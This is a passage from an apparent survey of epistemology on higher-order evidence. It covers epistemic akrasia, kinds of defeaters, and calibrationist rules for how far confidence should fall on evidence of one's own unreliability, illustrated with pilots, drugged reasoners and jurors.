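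Berto's case doesn't support splitting levels over Aisha's fuel, though. Berto gives up his original verdict because of the drug, and his akrasia concerns the belief he replaces it with. Christensen's defence of akrasia is therefore compatible with the defeat view.

In his other example, which involves no impairment, Chitra's philosophy professors have convinced her that only deductive reasoning can make a belief rational. They grant that beliefs based on past experience are usually accurate, but say such beliefs lack the right kind of support. At lunch she is confident that her sandwich will nourish her, as previous ones have, but she also thinks this confidence is irrational. The professors' theory is false, but she has expert testimony for it, and that testimony gives her no reason to worry about the sandwich.

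If Chitra is rational, Trust is too strict. Suppose she is 95% confident that the sandwich will nourish her and 80% confident that the rational credence in this is at most 0.7. Given that the rational credence is at most 0.7, Trust limits hers to 0.7. Even if she were certain of it given that the theory is false, her overall credence could be no higher than 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76. Christensen argues that she also violates New Rational Reflection. A defender of these principles could say that Chitra should be sure her professors are wrong. But Elga and Dorst both allow that people can rationally be unsure what rationality requires, so they would need to explain why her professors' theory is an exception.

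Dorst objects that someone like Berto must expect rational bets to lose money. Christensen replies that Berto would expect to lose only if he bet on the belief he mistakenly considers rational. It is actually rational for him to believe that the argument is invalid, so he should bet on that, and he would expect to win. He would in fact lose, because the pills are a placebo, but anyone with misleading evidence runs that risk. Evidence is still useful to him despite his akrasia. If someone offered him a prize for the right answer, he should look at the argument before replying, and then give the opposite of the answer that seemed right.

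Christensen also disagrees with Lasonen-Aarnio's claim that akratic thinkers must have bad dispositions. Suppose Berto judges one job candidate, Darren, slightly better than another, Dora, and then gets strong evidence that he tends to underrate women's files. Nothing about his response to the drug suggests that he would ignore that evidence. He keeps a belief he considers irrational only when he has reason to think its irrationality isn't a sign that it's wrong, and he has no such reason here.

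In *The rationality of epistemic akrasia* (2021), John Hawthorne, Yoaav Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio also defend rational akrasia. They criticize how Horowitz formulates the distinction between rational and irrational cases, and give examples, such as Chitra's, in which someone has evidence for a false theory of rationality. They add that akrasia can seem harmless when people have imperfect access to their own beliefs. Someone who doesn't realize she holds a belief can hardly be expected to notice that it conflicts with her view of what is rational.

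Christensen's examples suggest testing Aisha's and Irena's cases by asking whether each has reason to think that, in her situation, an irrational belief is no less likely to be true than a rational one. Chitra has such a reason when she eats her sandwich. She would not have one if she later went to medical school and miscalculated doses when tired, as Anya does, and Christensen expects that she would then lower her confidence. Aisha doesn't have one either, because hypoxic pilots who misread their instruments are usually wrong about their fuel.

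## What kind of defeater is evidence of your own unreliability?

Defenders of the defeat view need to explain how Aisha's altitude could take away her justification for believing that she has enough fuel. Epistemologists usually divide defeaters into two kinds, following John Pollock (1974). Evidence that thin air, a drug or brainwashing may have affected your thinking doesn't fit neatly into either kind.

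### Rebutting and undercutting defeat

A rebutting defeater is evidence that a belief is false. A black swan, for example, rebuts the belief that every swan is white. An undercutting defeater "attacks the connection between the evidence and the conclusion", in Pollock's words, without giving you a reason to think the belief false. In the usual example, which DiPaolo retells in *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent*, Coco sees a wall that looks red and believes that it is red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. White walls also look red under a red light, so the wall's appearance is now only weak evidence of its colour, though the wall may still be red.

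Aisha's altitude isn't a rebutting defeater, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, hypoxia has nothing to do with how much fuel there is. Irena's training manual isn't one either, since the school wanted its pupils to blame the government whether or not it had caused the famine. Christensen's drugged coffee comes closer. The coffee alone is no evidence about Ferdinand, but susceptible people almost always get the puzzle wrong, so if you are probably susceptible, your choosing an answer is evidence against it.

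Undercutting looks more promising, but it doesn't fit well when the evidence entails the conclusion. In DiPaolo's version of the pilot case, a full tank would take Andy 20,000 miles, and hers is three-quarters full. She has flown 5,000 of the 16,000 miles to Hawaii, so she has fuel for 15,000 miles and 11,000 left to fly. Joshua Schechter notes that a wall that looks red is less likely to be red if a red light is shining on it, but given Andy's figures, she is certain to have enough fuel whether or not she is short of oxygen. Pollock himself held that nothing can undercut a deductive reason.

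One could reply that the warning undercuts a different piece of evidence, the fact that Andy's calculation came out as "enough". This fact is good evidence about the fuel only if she calculates reliably, so hypoxia would undercut it just as a fault would undercut a gauge reading. But the reply explains her loss of justification only if her belief rested on that fact, and it seems to have rested on the figures themselves.

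*Higher-Order Defeat and Intellectual Responsibility*, by Ye, separates the kinds of defeat further with an example. A student has correctly proved a claim from some axioms. Her professor tells her that proving or disproving it takes skill far beyond hers, so her proof is probably wrong. Because there may be other proofs, this is only weak evidence that the claim doesn't follow from the axioms, and it is even weaker evidence that the claim is false. Yet it seems strong enough to require her to suspend judgment. Ye calls such evidence a "pure" higher-order defeater.

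The two kinds of news also differ in what they imply about the past. Hearing about the red light gives Coco no reason to think she was irrational to trust her eyes a minute ago, but Andy's warning suggests that she was already reasoning badly. Lasonen-Aarnio calls this the "retrospective aspect" of higher-order defeat. It is missing when the news concerns unreliability without irrationality, as when a doctor learns that lack of sleep made him overlook symptoms.

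Undercutting may be more complex than these contrasts make it look. *Undermining Defeat and Propositional Justification* (Melis 2016) builds on an earlier argument that undercutting defeat requires some higher-order reasoning and rebutting defeat doesn't. On this view, Bob only has to think about swans, but Coco has to think about how good her visual experience is as evidence. If Melis is right, Coco and Andy both have to think about their own grounds, so that can't be what sets Andy's case apart.

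### Does it deny the evidential link altogether?

Richard Feldman proposed a different contrast in 2005. The red light doesn't break the general connection between looking red and being red, and in his view the wall's appearance is still a reason to believe that it is red. Coco can't rely on that reason here. He suggested that higher-order evidence defeats a belief by giving a reason to deny "that there is an evidential connection at all".

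Christensen thinks this is partly right but offers a counterexample. Someone saw a yellow Hummer on a murder victim's street shortly after the killing, and you suspect Jocko because you believe he drives one. Then you learn that Jocko's Hummer was repossessed a month before the crime and that he now drives a used beige Hyundai. This is ordinary undercutting and involves no doubt about your reasoning. But it leaves no general connection between yellow Hummers at crime scenes and Jocko's guilt, so a defeater can remove such a connection without being higher-order.

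Feldman's description doesn't fit the pilot's case well either. It fits a case where an expert tells you that your kind of evidence is worthless. But Aisha can accept that she is probably hypoxic without denying that gauge readings are connected to fuel, because the doubt is about her ability to tell what the readings support. Christensen also locates the difference there, since evidence of your own unreliability requires you to bracket reasons that are still good. The counterexample doesn't threaten Feldman's main conclusion that such evidence can defeat beliefs even though it differs from ordinary undercutting.

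### It affects only the person it is about

Suppose you and a friend are working on the Ferdinand puzzle, and you both learn that someone drugged your coffee. Your friend has the same information as you, but only you have reason to doubt your own answer. Christensen calls this agent-relativity. It conflicts with the natural view that what a fact supports can depend on a person's background beliefs but not on who the person is.

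Christensen takes the idea from a puzzle of Kelly's. Alice and Ben have the same evidence for some claim. Alice concludes that it is true and tells Ben before he has made up his mind. If Ben counts her opinion as further support, he will have more support than Alice, who can't sensibly add her own belief to her list of reasons. Christensen replies that Ben can use Alice's opinion to check his own thinking, but Alice can't use it to check hers because the opinion is a product of that same thinking.

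One could restore the natural picture by counting "I am Alice" as part of Alice's evidence. Christensen doesn't object, but he points out that we would be adding it only because higher-order evidence makes the thinker's identity matter. He leaves open whether other evidence also works this way, and DiPaolo doubts that agent-relativity distinguishes higher-order defeaters from other defeaters.

The effect also extends to anyone who relies on the reasoning. A historian who reads the famine archive himself can ignore Irena's training manual, but one who has read only her summary can't. For the second historian, the manual is an ordinary undercutting defeater, because it makes her summary weaker evidence of what the documents show. The same evidence can therefore undercut one person's belief in the ordinary way and give another a reason to distrust her own judgment.

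### Does the content of the belief matter?

DiPaolo proposes another distinguishing feature, which he calls object-independence. He argues that whether you should revise a belief in response to higher-order evidence doesn't depend on what you believe. If Andy had concluded that she didn't have enough fuel, the oxygen warning would have given her just as much reason to reconsider. He imagines an air traffic controller who cuts her off when she tries to explain her conclusion, because she needs to lower her confidence whatever she concluded. By contrast, if Coco already believed that the wall wasn't red, learning about the red light would give her no reason to abandon that belief.

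In DiPaolo's other example, Ron, a Republican, and Don, a Democrat, each think their own party is somewhat likely to win an election. Then both learn that they tend to be underconfident about political outcomes they want. Each should become more confident, though they believe opposite things. DiPaolo therefore claims only that *whether* to revise is independent of the belief's content, since how to revise can depend on it.

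Brainwashing is a harder test because it often pushes people towards one conclusion. If Irena had read the archive and concluded that the government was innocent, the manual would give her no reason to lose confidence, since she would have reached that conclusion despite the conditioning.

The manual can make a former pupil's verdict that the archive incriminates the government almost worthless as evidence, while leaving the opposite verdict quite informative. Suppose Irena began by thinking the archive equally likely to incriminate or clear the government. Former pupils misread nine in ten archives that clear it, and suppose they misread one in a hundred that incriminate it. If all we knew was that a former pupil had found the archive incriminating, we should be about 52% confident that it was (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90)). If she had found that it cleared the government, we should be about 91%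 confident that it did (0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01)).

The same goes for Christensen's over-optimistic weather forecaster. If she learns of her optimism after predicting sun, she should be less confident in her prediction, but if she had predicted rain, she should probably be more confident in it.

DiPaolo could reply that becoming more confident is also a revision, as it is for Ron and Don, so the forecaster has to revise either way. But then Coco's case may turn out to be object-independent too. Suppose she was fairly sure that the wall wasn't red and was puzzled that it looked red. The light explains why it looked red, so she should become more confident that it isn't. If raising her confidence counts as revision, she should revise no matter which belief she started with. If only lowering it counts, whether Irena should revise depends on the content of her belief.

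Ordinary undercutting defeaters can also apply regardless of what a person believes. If a pilot learns that her fuel gauge gives random readings, she should stop trusting it whether it reads full or empty. Object-independence thus seems to depend on whether an influence favours one answer, not on whether it affects a mind or an instrument. DiPaolo allows that there may be exceptions and says that they wouldn't undermine his argument, which concerns the standard cases. But influences that favour one answer are not unusual, and they include wishful thinking, indoctrination and the priming in Vavova's experiment.

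DiPaolo uses object-independence to argue for an account of how higher-order defeat works. He distinguishes object-given reasons, which concern the truth of what you believe, from state-given reasons, which concern the value of believing it. For example, the apparent design in nature is supposed to be an object-given reason to believe in God, while Pascal's wager, which appeals to the terrible consequences of not believing, is a state-given one. DiPaolo suggests that the oxygen warning gives Andy a state-given reason against her belief, because it is evidence that something is epistemically wrong with holding it, perhaps that the belief is irrational or isn't knowledge. This reason can outweigh her evidence about the fuel without weakening that evidence.

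The account could hold without object-independence, since other features of higher-order defeat might support it. But DiPaolo admits that he has no theory of how to weigh the two kinds of reason. In *Dispossessing Defeat*, Javier González de Prado objects that evidence of unreliability seems to weaken the case for the belief itself, rather than leaving that case intact and adding a reason on the other side, as might happen if being wrong became more harmful.

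### Can you lose the use of a good reason?

González de Prado's own explanation, used earlier to defend bracketing, is that the reasons are as strong as ever but the thinker no longer possesses them. He starts from the idea that what you ought to believe depends only on the reasons you possess. Suppose you know that one envelope contains $100, and that one of 999 others contains $1,000 while the rest are empty. There is an excellent reason to choose the envelope with $1,000, but you should take the $100 because you don't know which envelope that is.

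You can know a fact without possessing it as a reason. A layperson and a physicist may see the same tracks in a bubble chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, but only the physicist can use them as a reason to believe that a particular interaction took place. According to González de Prado, to possess a reason you must be in a position to treat it as a reason competently, which means exercising a reliable disposition to rely on such facts only when they really are reasons.

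In his main example, Jane correctly works out that she owes her friend Olga $55. Then she learns that she has taken a pill that very probably makes her arithmetic unreliable. The pill had no effect on her, so the figures still entail her answer. But if she went on relying on her calculation, she would be showing a disposition that often leads people to rely on bad reasons. She therefore no longer possesses the figures as a conclusive reason to believe that she owes $55, and should suspend judgment. Her remaining reasons support suspending judgment, so she doesn't have to choose between following her reasons and avoiding akrasia.

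One objection is that the pill can't have taken away Jane's competence, because it did nothing to her arithmetic. González de Prado answers with the example of a basketball player who shoots very accurately but shoots every time she gets the ball, even when a defender is almost certain to block her. She is good at shooting but not at knowing when to shoot. Jane can still calculate, but relying on her calculation now would show a similar lack of judgment about when to use that skill.

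This explains how news of the drug can matter even when the drug itself doesn't. The explanation also depends on moving from a bad disposition to an irrational belief, a step Lasonen-Aarnio would reject. González de Prado connects the two by claiming that the reasons a person has depend on which dispositions she would show in using them. Someone not already inclined towards the defeat view could say that Jane still has a perfectly good reason and would merely be reckless to use it.

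His account also works only for limited doubts. If someone had reason to distrust all her reasoning, including her reasoning about how to respond to doubt, she would no longer possess any reasons. González de Prado thinks this is a limit on rational self-doubt in general, and that a person in that state could not be assessed as rational or irrational.

### Is the belief no longer properly based?

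Other philosophers appeal to the distinction between what it is rational for a person to believe and what she rationally believes. Silva (2016), in *How Doxastic Justification Helps Us Solve the Puzzle of Misleading Higher-Order Evidence*, uses it to accept three claims that seem to conflict: beliefs should fit the evidence, they should cohere with one another, and higher-order evidence can be misleading. On this approach, Aisha's readings still justify believing that she has enough fuel, but she can't justifiably hold that belief, because after the news she can't base it properly on the readings.

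Ye reports an argument by Han van Wietmarschen that she can't. To keep her belief, Aisha has to dismiss the evidence of hypoxia as misleading. Her reasoning then becomes "these are the readings, and I am not hypoxic, so I have enough fuel". She has no justification for the premise that she is not hypoxic, so this argument is bad even though her original one was good.

Ye first notes that the account has to show that Aisha *can't* base her belief properly. If she had merely based it badly, the remedy would be to keep the belief and base it better. She then denies that Aisha's reasoning needs the extra premise. Aisha can reason from her readings to the fuel as she did before, without considering whether she is hypoxic. Perhaps she also needs to believe that the readings support her conclusion, and the news makes that belief unjustified. Ye has two replies:

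- Some higher-order evidence doesn't cast doubt on that belief, such as the news that a doctor overlooks symptoms.
- The belief about support needs the same explanation as the belief about fuel. If the news spoils the basis of that belief too, we have to look for another belief behind it, and so on. Eventually we reach something as basic as "'P' and 'if P then Q' support 'Q'", which doesn't rest on further reasoning. A drug that makes people bad at puzzles needn't give them any reason to doubt that.

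She adds that some beliefs don't result from reasoning. If a perfectly reliable clairvoyant gets misleading evidence that a drug has impaired her clairvoyance, her beliefs can still come from the same reliable process.

Defenders of the basing account could insist that reasoning well includes considering reasons to think you are reasoning badly. But Ye thinks someone can reason perfectly while doubting whether she is doing so, and these defenders also face the regress. González de Prado further objects that if Aisha's evidence still justifies only her original belief, the cautious response of suspending judgment wouldn't be justified either.

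Ye proposes that justification requires intellectual responsibility, which means doing what others can reasonably expect of you to make sure your belief is true. Her example is George, who believes that second-hand smoke is harmless because a reliable source once told him so. His belief fits the evidence he has, but he has been too lazy to notice the well-publicized research against it. Ye thinks that once you learn you are probably unreliable, you cannot responsibly keep your belief. Her account covers both the doctor who misses symptoms and the pilot who may have miscalculated. But it leaves "reasonably expect" vague, and a defender of the steadfast view may reply that an irresponsible person can still have a justified belief.

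### Several mechanisms in court

Higher-order defeat may work through more than one mechanism. De Benedetto and Peruzzi argue that cross-examination mainly aims at higher-order defeat of a witness's testimony, and that this defeat seems to work in at least four ways. A judge may set the testimony aside, which they compare to bracketing. A lawyer may also undercut the link between the testimony and guilt, produce reasons for distrust that outweigh the testimony, or show that the witness lacked the competence to judge what happened.

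De Benedetto and Peruzzi illustrate the last of these with the trial of the "Port Hope 8", members of a Canadian motorcycle club charged over the killing of William Matiyek in an Ontario bar in 1978. A witness, David Gillispie, testified that just before the shooting he heard one of the accused make a remark suggesting that they had planned it. Under cross-examination, he admitted that he had been very drunk and that his memory of the night was hazy. The remark was also missing from his first statement to the police and appeared only months later. They think this greatly weakened his testimony by casting doubt on his ability to report anything reliably from that night.

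They suggest that the variety they find may reflect several mechanisms, or one that nobody has described well enough yet. They don't choose between these interpretations, and they present their case for pluralism as provisional.

The courtroom cases, however, probably don't involve the same kind of defeater as Aisha's. Gillispie's drinking gave *him* a reason to distrust his own memory, but for the jurors it was a fact about one of their sources, much like the red light. It made his testimony a worse guide to what happened for everyone in the courtroom. De Benedetto and Peruzzi don't list agent-relativity among the features that cross-examination shares with higher-order defeat. They do list object-independence, arguing that poor lighting would undermine a witness's report whether the report helped or hurt the defendant. But poor lighting looks like another ordinary undercutting defeater,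 one that works whatever the report's content. A closer parallel to Aisha would be Christensen's juror, who learns that someone drugged *her* before she weighed the evidence.

### Is almost all evidence higher-order?

The search for a special kind of defeater assumes that higher-order evidence is a special kind of evidence. Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, argue that it isn't. Suppose you find wood shavings on the floor of Roger's office. You aren't sure how strongly they support the claim that he carves wood there, since he could have brought them in on his boots. If you learned that this evidence was strong, you should become more confident that he carves there. So if you learned that he does carve there, you should become more confident that the evidence was strong.

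This follows from a symmetry in probability. Write C for "Roger carves in his office" and S for "the shavings strongly support C". Then:

P(C | S) > P(C) if and only if P(S | C) > P(S)

Both sides mean that C and S are more likely to be true together than if they were independent. For example, suppose you are 50% confident of S, and would be 90% confident of C if S were true and 50% confident if it were false. Your confidence in C is then 70%. If you learn that C is true, your confidence in S should rise to about 64% (0.45 ÷ 0.70). In the same way, seeing a coin land heads is some evidence that it is biased towards heads.

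The general argument has four premises:

1. If learning one claim should change your credence in another, the first is evidence about the second.
2. Evidence about how confident your current evidence should make you of a claim is higher-order evidence about that claim.
3. You should typically be unsure exactly how confident your evidence should make you.
4. A claim is typically more likely to be true if your evidence supports it than if it doesn't.

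It follows that learning almost anything gives you some evidence about how well your earlier evidence supported what you learned. Skipper would reject the third premise because he thinks you should always be certain about what you should believe. Hedden and Dorst expect extreme level-splitters to reject the fourth.

They conclude that we should classify the paths by which evidence supports a claim, rather than the evidence itself. Roughly, a path is higher-order if it runs through a claim about how strongly your evidence supports the conclusion. The same fact can support a conclusion by both kinds of path. They also warn that anyone who thinks higher-order evidence breaks the standard rules of probability may have to say that they almost never apply. A speaker at the 2026 AAP conference, a meeting of Australasian philosophers, took up this problem.

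Their argument works best against definitions that count any evidence about evidential support as higher-order. It is weaker against Chen and Worsnip's definition, which requires that the evidence affect your belief *only* through what it indicates about rationality. Watching Roger carve doesn't meet that requirement, because it is direct evidence that he carves.

It also doesn't settle how to treat Aisha's altitude. The argument about Roger shows that evidence about what your evidence supports is everywhere, but not that evidence of your own unreliability is. Watching him carve gives you at most a slight reason to doubt your reasoning, whereas the altitude gives Aisha a strong one. On Ye's view, the altitude does this without being evidence about what her readings support.

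## How far should confidence fall?

Most philosophers who think Aisha should lose confidence think she should drop to about 0.5, apparently because pilots at her altitude get this kind of calculation right half the time. If they got it right 60% of the time, 0.6 would seem natural. *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (Schoenfield 2015) divides this view into two principles. The first is that your credence should equal your expected reliability, which is the probability you should assign to your judgment on the question being correct. The second, Independence, is that you should estimate that reliability without relying on the reasoning in doubt.

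Calibrationism needs Independence to rule out the reasoning of Schoenfield's "cocky pilot", who, like Christensen's Amelia, infers from his own answer that he is reliable. He satisfies the first principle because his credence matches his estimate of his reliability, but the two match only because he used his answer to raise the estimate.

### The Calibration Rule and the equal weight view

Roger White's Calibration Rule is that when you draw a conclusion from some evidence, your credence in it should equal your prior expected reliability on that question. White discusses the rule without fully endorsing it in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), where he asks whether people should treat their own beliefs as they treat other people's, as more or less reliable indicators of the facts.

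If you are unsure how reliable you are, your expected reliability is the average of the levels of reliability you might have, weighted by how likely each is. In Christensen's coffee case, you have a 20% chance of being immune and almost certainly right, and an 80% chance of being susceptible and almost certainly wrong. Your expected reliability is therefore about 0.2, so by the rule you should be about 20% confident that Ferdinand is not a bull.

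Reliability in White's sense is a tendency to get things right. Even a broken thermometer can happen to give the correct temperature, so Aisha's success on this occasion doesn't show that she was reliable.

Elga's equal weight view, from *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), combines calibration with Independence. On this view, when an adviser disagrees with you, your confidence in your own answer should match the prior chance that you, rather than the adviser, would be right, given what you now know about the circumstances of the disagreement. Calibration is the requirement that your confidence match this chance, and Independence is the requirement that the chance be the one you would have assigned before thinking the disputed question through.

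Elga argues for the view by imagining a horse race. You watch it with a friend who you think is as good as you at judging races. You think Horse A won and she thinks Horse B did. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right. After a hundred such disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times, and you would conclude that you are the better judge without checking a single result. Elga finds this absurd even if you really are the better judge.

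Elga uses "prior" to mean the opinion you have when you set certain considerations aside. It can't just mean "earlier", because you may have settled the question years before you met the friend. If your opinion of Jennifer Lopez comes partly from tabloids and partly from meeting her, someone can sensibly ask what you think of her apart from the tabloids. Aisha can likewise ask how likely a pilot at her altitude is to get the answer right, apart from her own calculation.

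How far your confidence should fall can depend heavily on the circumstances of the disagreement. If your friend can't think straight in hot weather and you can, you may be 80% confident in advance that she would be the one at fault if you disagreed on a hot day. When you do disagree on a hot day, you should then be 80% confident that she is at fault. Elga also discusses a modest restaurant bill that you divide into shares of $28 and your friend into shares of $280. Her answer seems insane to you, and you would have expected to be right in a disagreement like that, so you can favour your own answer. You can no longer do so if your answer seems equally insane to her and each of you has sometimes been right in past disagreements of this kind.

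### What does Aisha have to set aside?

Ye compares evidence to a knife. If you are diagnosed with a brain disease that will make your hands shake, you shouldn't use the knife, even though it is as sharp as ever and even if the diagnosis is wrong. The analogy makes bracketing evidence seem reasonable, but it isn't precise about exactly which evidence to bracket.

In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen addresses this question with a variant of his example of Amelia the pilot. Alicia hears the same facts about Karla, Kayla and the twins from a reliable source, and correctly becomes 0.99 confident of a conclusion that follows from them. Then she learns that someone gave her a drug. People who become highly confident through this kind of reasoning while on the drug are wrong 30% of the time, even when they feel clear-headed. She lowers her credence to about 0.7.

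You can sometimes judge from the evidence how reliable someone is at assessing it, which is a problem for the view that Alicia should set hers aside. Suppose your friend is bad at dividing bills that have 7s in them, and tonight's bill has three. When she disagrees with you, you should take her trouble with 7s into account, and you couldn't do that if you had to ignore the figures on the bill.

Setting aside only her own train of thought would not be enough, because she could still use the fact that her premises entail the conclusion. Given that fact, the conclusion is almost certainly true, whatever the drug did to her.

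Christensen answers that she must set aside the direct bearing of her evidence on the question and can't assume that her reasoning was good, but she may still use facts about how she reasoned. For example, she can consider that she felt alert, that the problem involved birthdays, or that the drug doesn't affect thinking about people whose names begin with K or L.

This distinction is meant to answer an objection, raised by several philosophers, that the details of someone's reasoning are often relevant to whether to trust it. In an example Christensen adapts from Andrew Moon, a reliable source tells Boris that Peggy is at the party, and that if she is, Quinn is unreliable about where she is. Quinn, about whom Boris knows nothing else, then says that Peggy isn't there. Boris seems entitled to dismiss this, yet he appears to do so by relying on the belief that Quinn disputes. Christensen replies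 that Boris doesn't need that belief. He can reason that he trusted a source he knew to be reliable, that a stranger contradicted the source, that the source had warned him about the stranger, and that people in that position are usually right.

Setting aside the bearing of your evidence also doesn't always mean losing confidence in your conclusion. Freny, a doctor, reads a blood test that rules out one disease straightforwardly and another only through complicated statistics. She then learns that she has taken a drug that impairs only complicated statistical thinking. She sets aside what the test shows about both diseases. But she still knows that a competent doctor, thinking in a way the drug doesn't affect, took the test to rule out the first disease, so she can stay confident that her patient doesn't have it. She has no such assurance about the second disease, because the drug affects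 the thinking needed to rule it out.

People often hear the warning before they look at the evidence, so they never form an opinion that they could later correct. Christensen suggests that they should ask how likely the claim is to be true, supposing that someone relevantly like them had arrived at the credence the evidence actually supports. On this proposal, it doesn't matter whether the warning comes before or after the evidence, which seems right. Unlike White's rule, it also makes the right level of confidence depend on how strongly the evidence actually supports the claim.

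### A verdict as an instrument reading

White's rule needs to be adjusted for how likely the claim was before anyone reasoned about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an estimate of reliability has to take such base rates into account. One way to do this is to treat the conclusion as an instrument reading and ask how often the instrument would give that reading if the claim were true, and how often if it were false.

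Let H be the claim, and let p be the credence you should have in H apart from the reasoning in doubt. Let a be the chance that you would conclude H if it were true, and b the chance that you would conclude H if it were false. After you conclude H, your credence in it should be:

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a and b are equal, you are as likely to conclude H when it is false as when it is true, so your verdict is no evidence about H and the formula gives p. If nothing else Aisha knows favours either answer, p is 0.5 and so is her final credence. But if her ground crew nearly always put in enough fuel, so that she should have been 0.8 confident of having enough before she did any calculation, she should return to 0.8.

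The formula also applies when an influence favours one answer. In an example with invented figures, a juror's prior credence in guilt is 0.5. Without priming, she has a 0.90 chance of concluding "guilty" if the defendant is guilty and a 0.10 chance if he is innocent. Priming towards guilt raises these chances to 0.98 and 0.40.

If 100 primed jurors judge guilty defendants and another 100 judge innocent ones, 98 of the first group and 40 of the second conclude "guilty". So 98 of the 138 guilty verdicts are correct, or 71%. Of the 62 jurors who conclude "innocent", 60 are correct, or 97%. The table also covers a juror who knows only how likely it is that someone primed her.

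| Chance that she was primed | Chance of "guilty" if he is guilty | Chance of "guilty" if he is innocent | Credence in guilt after "guilty" | Credence in innocence after "innocent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 70% | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

So a juror who learns that someone primed her toward a guilty verdict should drop from 0.90 to 0.71 if she concluded "guilty". If she concluded "innocent", she should become *more* confident, because she reached that verdict despite the priming. Primed jurors in this example are right 79% of the time overall, so a rule based only on overall reliability would make her too confident in "guilty" and not confident enough in "innocent".

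The size of the change depends on which way an influence pushes and how strongly. People who learn of a real influence seldom know these details, and without them they can't estimate a and b precisely. They can still use the formula to see what they would need to find out.

Christensen points out that the dramatic cases differ from ordinary ones only in degree. A drug that affected one person in ten thousand would hardly matter, and a cup of coffee might improve someone's reasoning. An account of how far confidence should move therefore has to cover most beliefs people form by reasoning.

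### Does good reasoning still count?

Under White's rule, your confidence depends only on the conclusion you drew and how reliable you should expect to be, whatever your evidence supports. Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, show why this is a problem using the case of two anaesthesiologists, Anton and Anna, who have to choose between doses A and B for a patient. Their shared medical evidence strongly supports B. Anton concludes that B is right, but Anna makes a mistake and concludes that A is right. The hospital chef then confesses that he put mushrooms in their food that leave doctors choosing the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were in fact harmless, but neither doctor has any reason to suspect this. Under White's rule, Anton should be 0.6 confident of B and Anna should be 0.6 confident of A, and both would then be fully rational.

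The rule gives a worse result when you have no reason to doubt your reasoning. Suppose your evidence supports a claim to degree 0.8, so you expect to be right 80% of the time. On this occasion you make a mistake and become 0.8 confident that the claim is false. Your confidence satisfies the rule, even though you reached it by misreading your evidence.

A defender of the rule can recover part of what is missing, because how reliable you expect to be depends partly on the kind of evidence you have. If it rains on 75% of days with data like today's, and you are certain to read the data correctly, your expected reliability in predicting rain is 0.75. You can also take into account how convinced you are, since people are presumably right more often when an answer seems obvious than when they barely lean towards it. But your conviction reflects only how strong the evidence *seems*, and Anna may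 have found the case for dose A as convincing as Anton found the case for B.

Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose a different rule, Evidential Calibration. When your evidence favours a claim over its denial, your credence in the claim should equal the expected reliability of your educated guess that it is true. An educated guess is the answer you would give if you had to choose, whether or not you believe it. Under this rule, both doctors should still drop to 0.6 after the chef's news, but both should be 0.6 confident in dose B, because their evidence favours B. If Anna ends up 0.6 confident in dose A, she isn't fully rational.

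The rule also avoids the false track record that was a problem for the level-splitting view. If Anton works out the doses for a long series of patients under the same warning, he should be 0.6 confident in each answer and so expect about 60% of them to be right. He therefore can't infer from his answers that the mushrooms never affected him.

### Schoenfield's dilemma

Calibrationists have to say which claim should receive the credence that matches your reliability. Schoenfield argues that they face problems whether they choose the claim you judged to be true, as in White's rule, or the claim your evidence best supports, as in Evidential Calibration.

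If it is the claim you judged to be true, she thinks being rational becomes too easy. Most people have good evidence that they are reliable at everyday tasks. She has plenty of evidence, for example, that she reasons well about coins in the morning after her coffee. Suppose that one morning she sees a coin land heads 100 times in a row and concludes that the next toss will be tails. Her record gives her a high expected reliability, so under the rule she should be confident of tails. Under Independence, she can't lower her expected reliability because she reasoned badly on this occasion, for the same reason that Aisha can't raise hers because she reasoned well.

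A calibrationist could say that matching your credence to your reliability is necessary for rationality but not sufficient, so that someone who misread her evidence has no rational option left. Schoenfield's example of a pilot illustrates why this might be unhelpful. Suppose that her readings settle whether she has enough fuel to go on, that she judged that she does, and that pilots like her are right 60% of the time. If she judged correctly, she should be 0.6 confident and turn back, since she won't risk a 40% chance of death for a weekend in Hawaii. If she judged wrongly, no credence is rational for her. So turning back can be rational for her only if she has enough fuel to go on, and she might fairly wonder why she should care about being rational.

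The other candidate is the claim your evidence best supports. Schoenfield imagines judging from weather data that tomorrow will be sunny. An oracle then tells her that the data support rain, and that she always gets this wrong because she invents silly arguments for sun when the prospect of rain depresses her, and predicts rain when the prospect of sun makes her afraid of disappointment. Her expected reliability is now close to zero. Since her evidence supports rain, under Evidential Calibration she should be almost certain that it *won't* rain, even though everything the oracle told her suggests that it will.

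She also argues that this version of the view is unmotivated, and the comparison with instruments suggests why. You can use a thermometer's reliability to judge how far to trust the temperature it shows, but not how far to trust the temperature it should have shown, which is roughly what Anna has to do when she becomes 0.6 confident of a dose she judged to be wrong. Supporters can reply that Anna's evidence justifies that credence even if she can't hold it justifiably. Christensen acknowledges that the difficulties Schoenfield raises extend to Sliwa and Horowitz's proposal. His own suggestion for people who hear the warning first also starts from the credence the evidence supports, so it seems open to the oracle objection.

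The dilemma matters less for Aisha than for Anna. Aisha judged that she has enough fuel and her evidence supports that conclusion, so both versions of calibrationism give her the same credence. They disagree only about people who have misread their evidence. So someone could be confident that Aisha should drop to 0.5 without a settled view on what Anna should think. But the dilemma casts doubt on the explanation of why Aisha should drop, since a principle that gives the wrong answer for Anna may not be the true reason in Aisha's case. Schoenfield concludes that calibration isn't a requirement on rational belief, and looks for another role for it. Principles that tie credence to what is rational, such as Dorst's Trust, don't mention reliability, but they also don't settle how far a given warning should change your view of what is rational.

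### Less resilient instead of lower

Perhaps some news of this kind should leave your credence where it is but make it easier to shift. Steglich-Petersen develops this idea in *Higher-Order Defeat and Doxastic Resilience*. A credence is resilient if new evidence would change it only a little. Suppose a coin may be biased, and you treat every possible bias as equally likely. Your credence that the next toss will land heads is 0.5, and it is still 0.5 after 90 tosses, half of them heads. Five heads in a row would have raised it to about 0.86 before those tosses, but would raise it only to about 0.53 after them.

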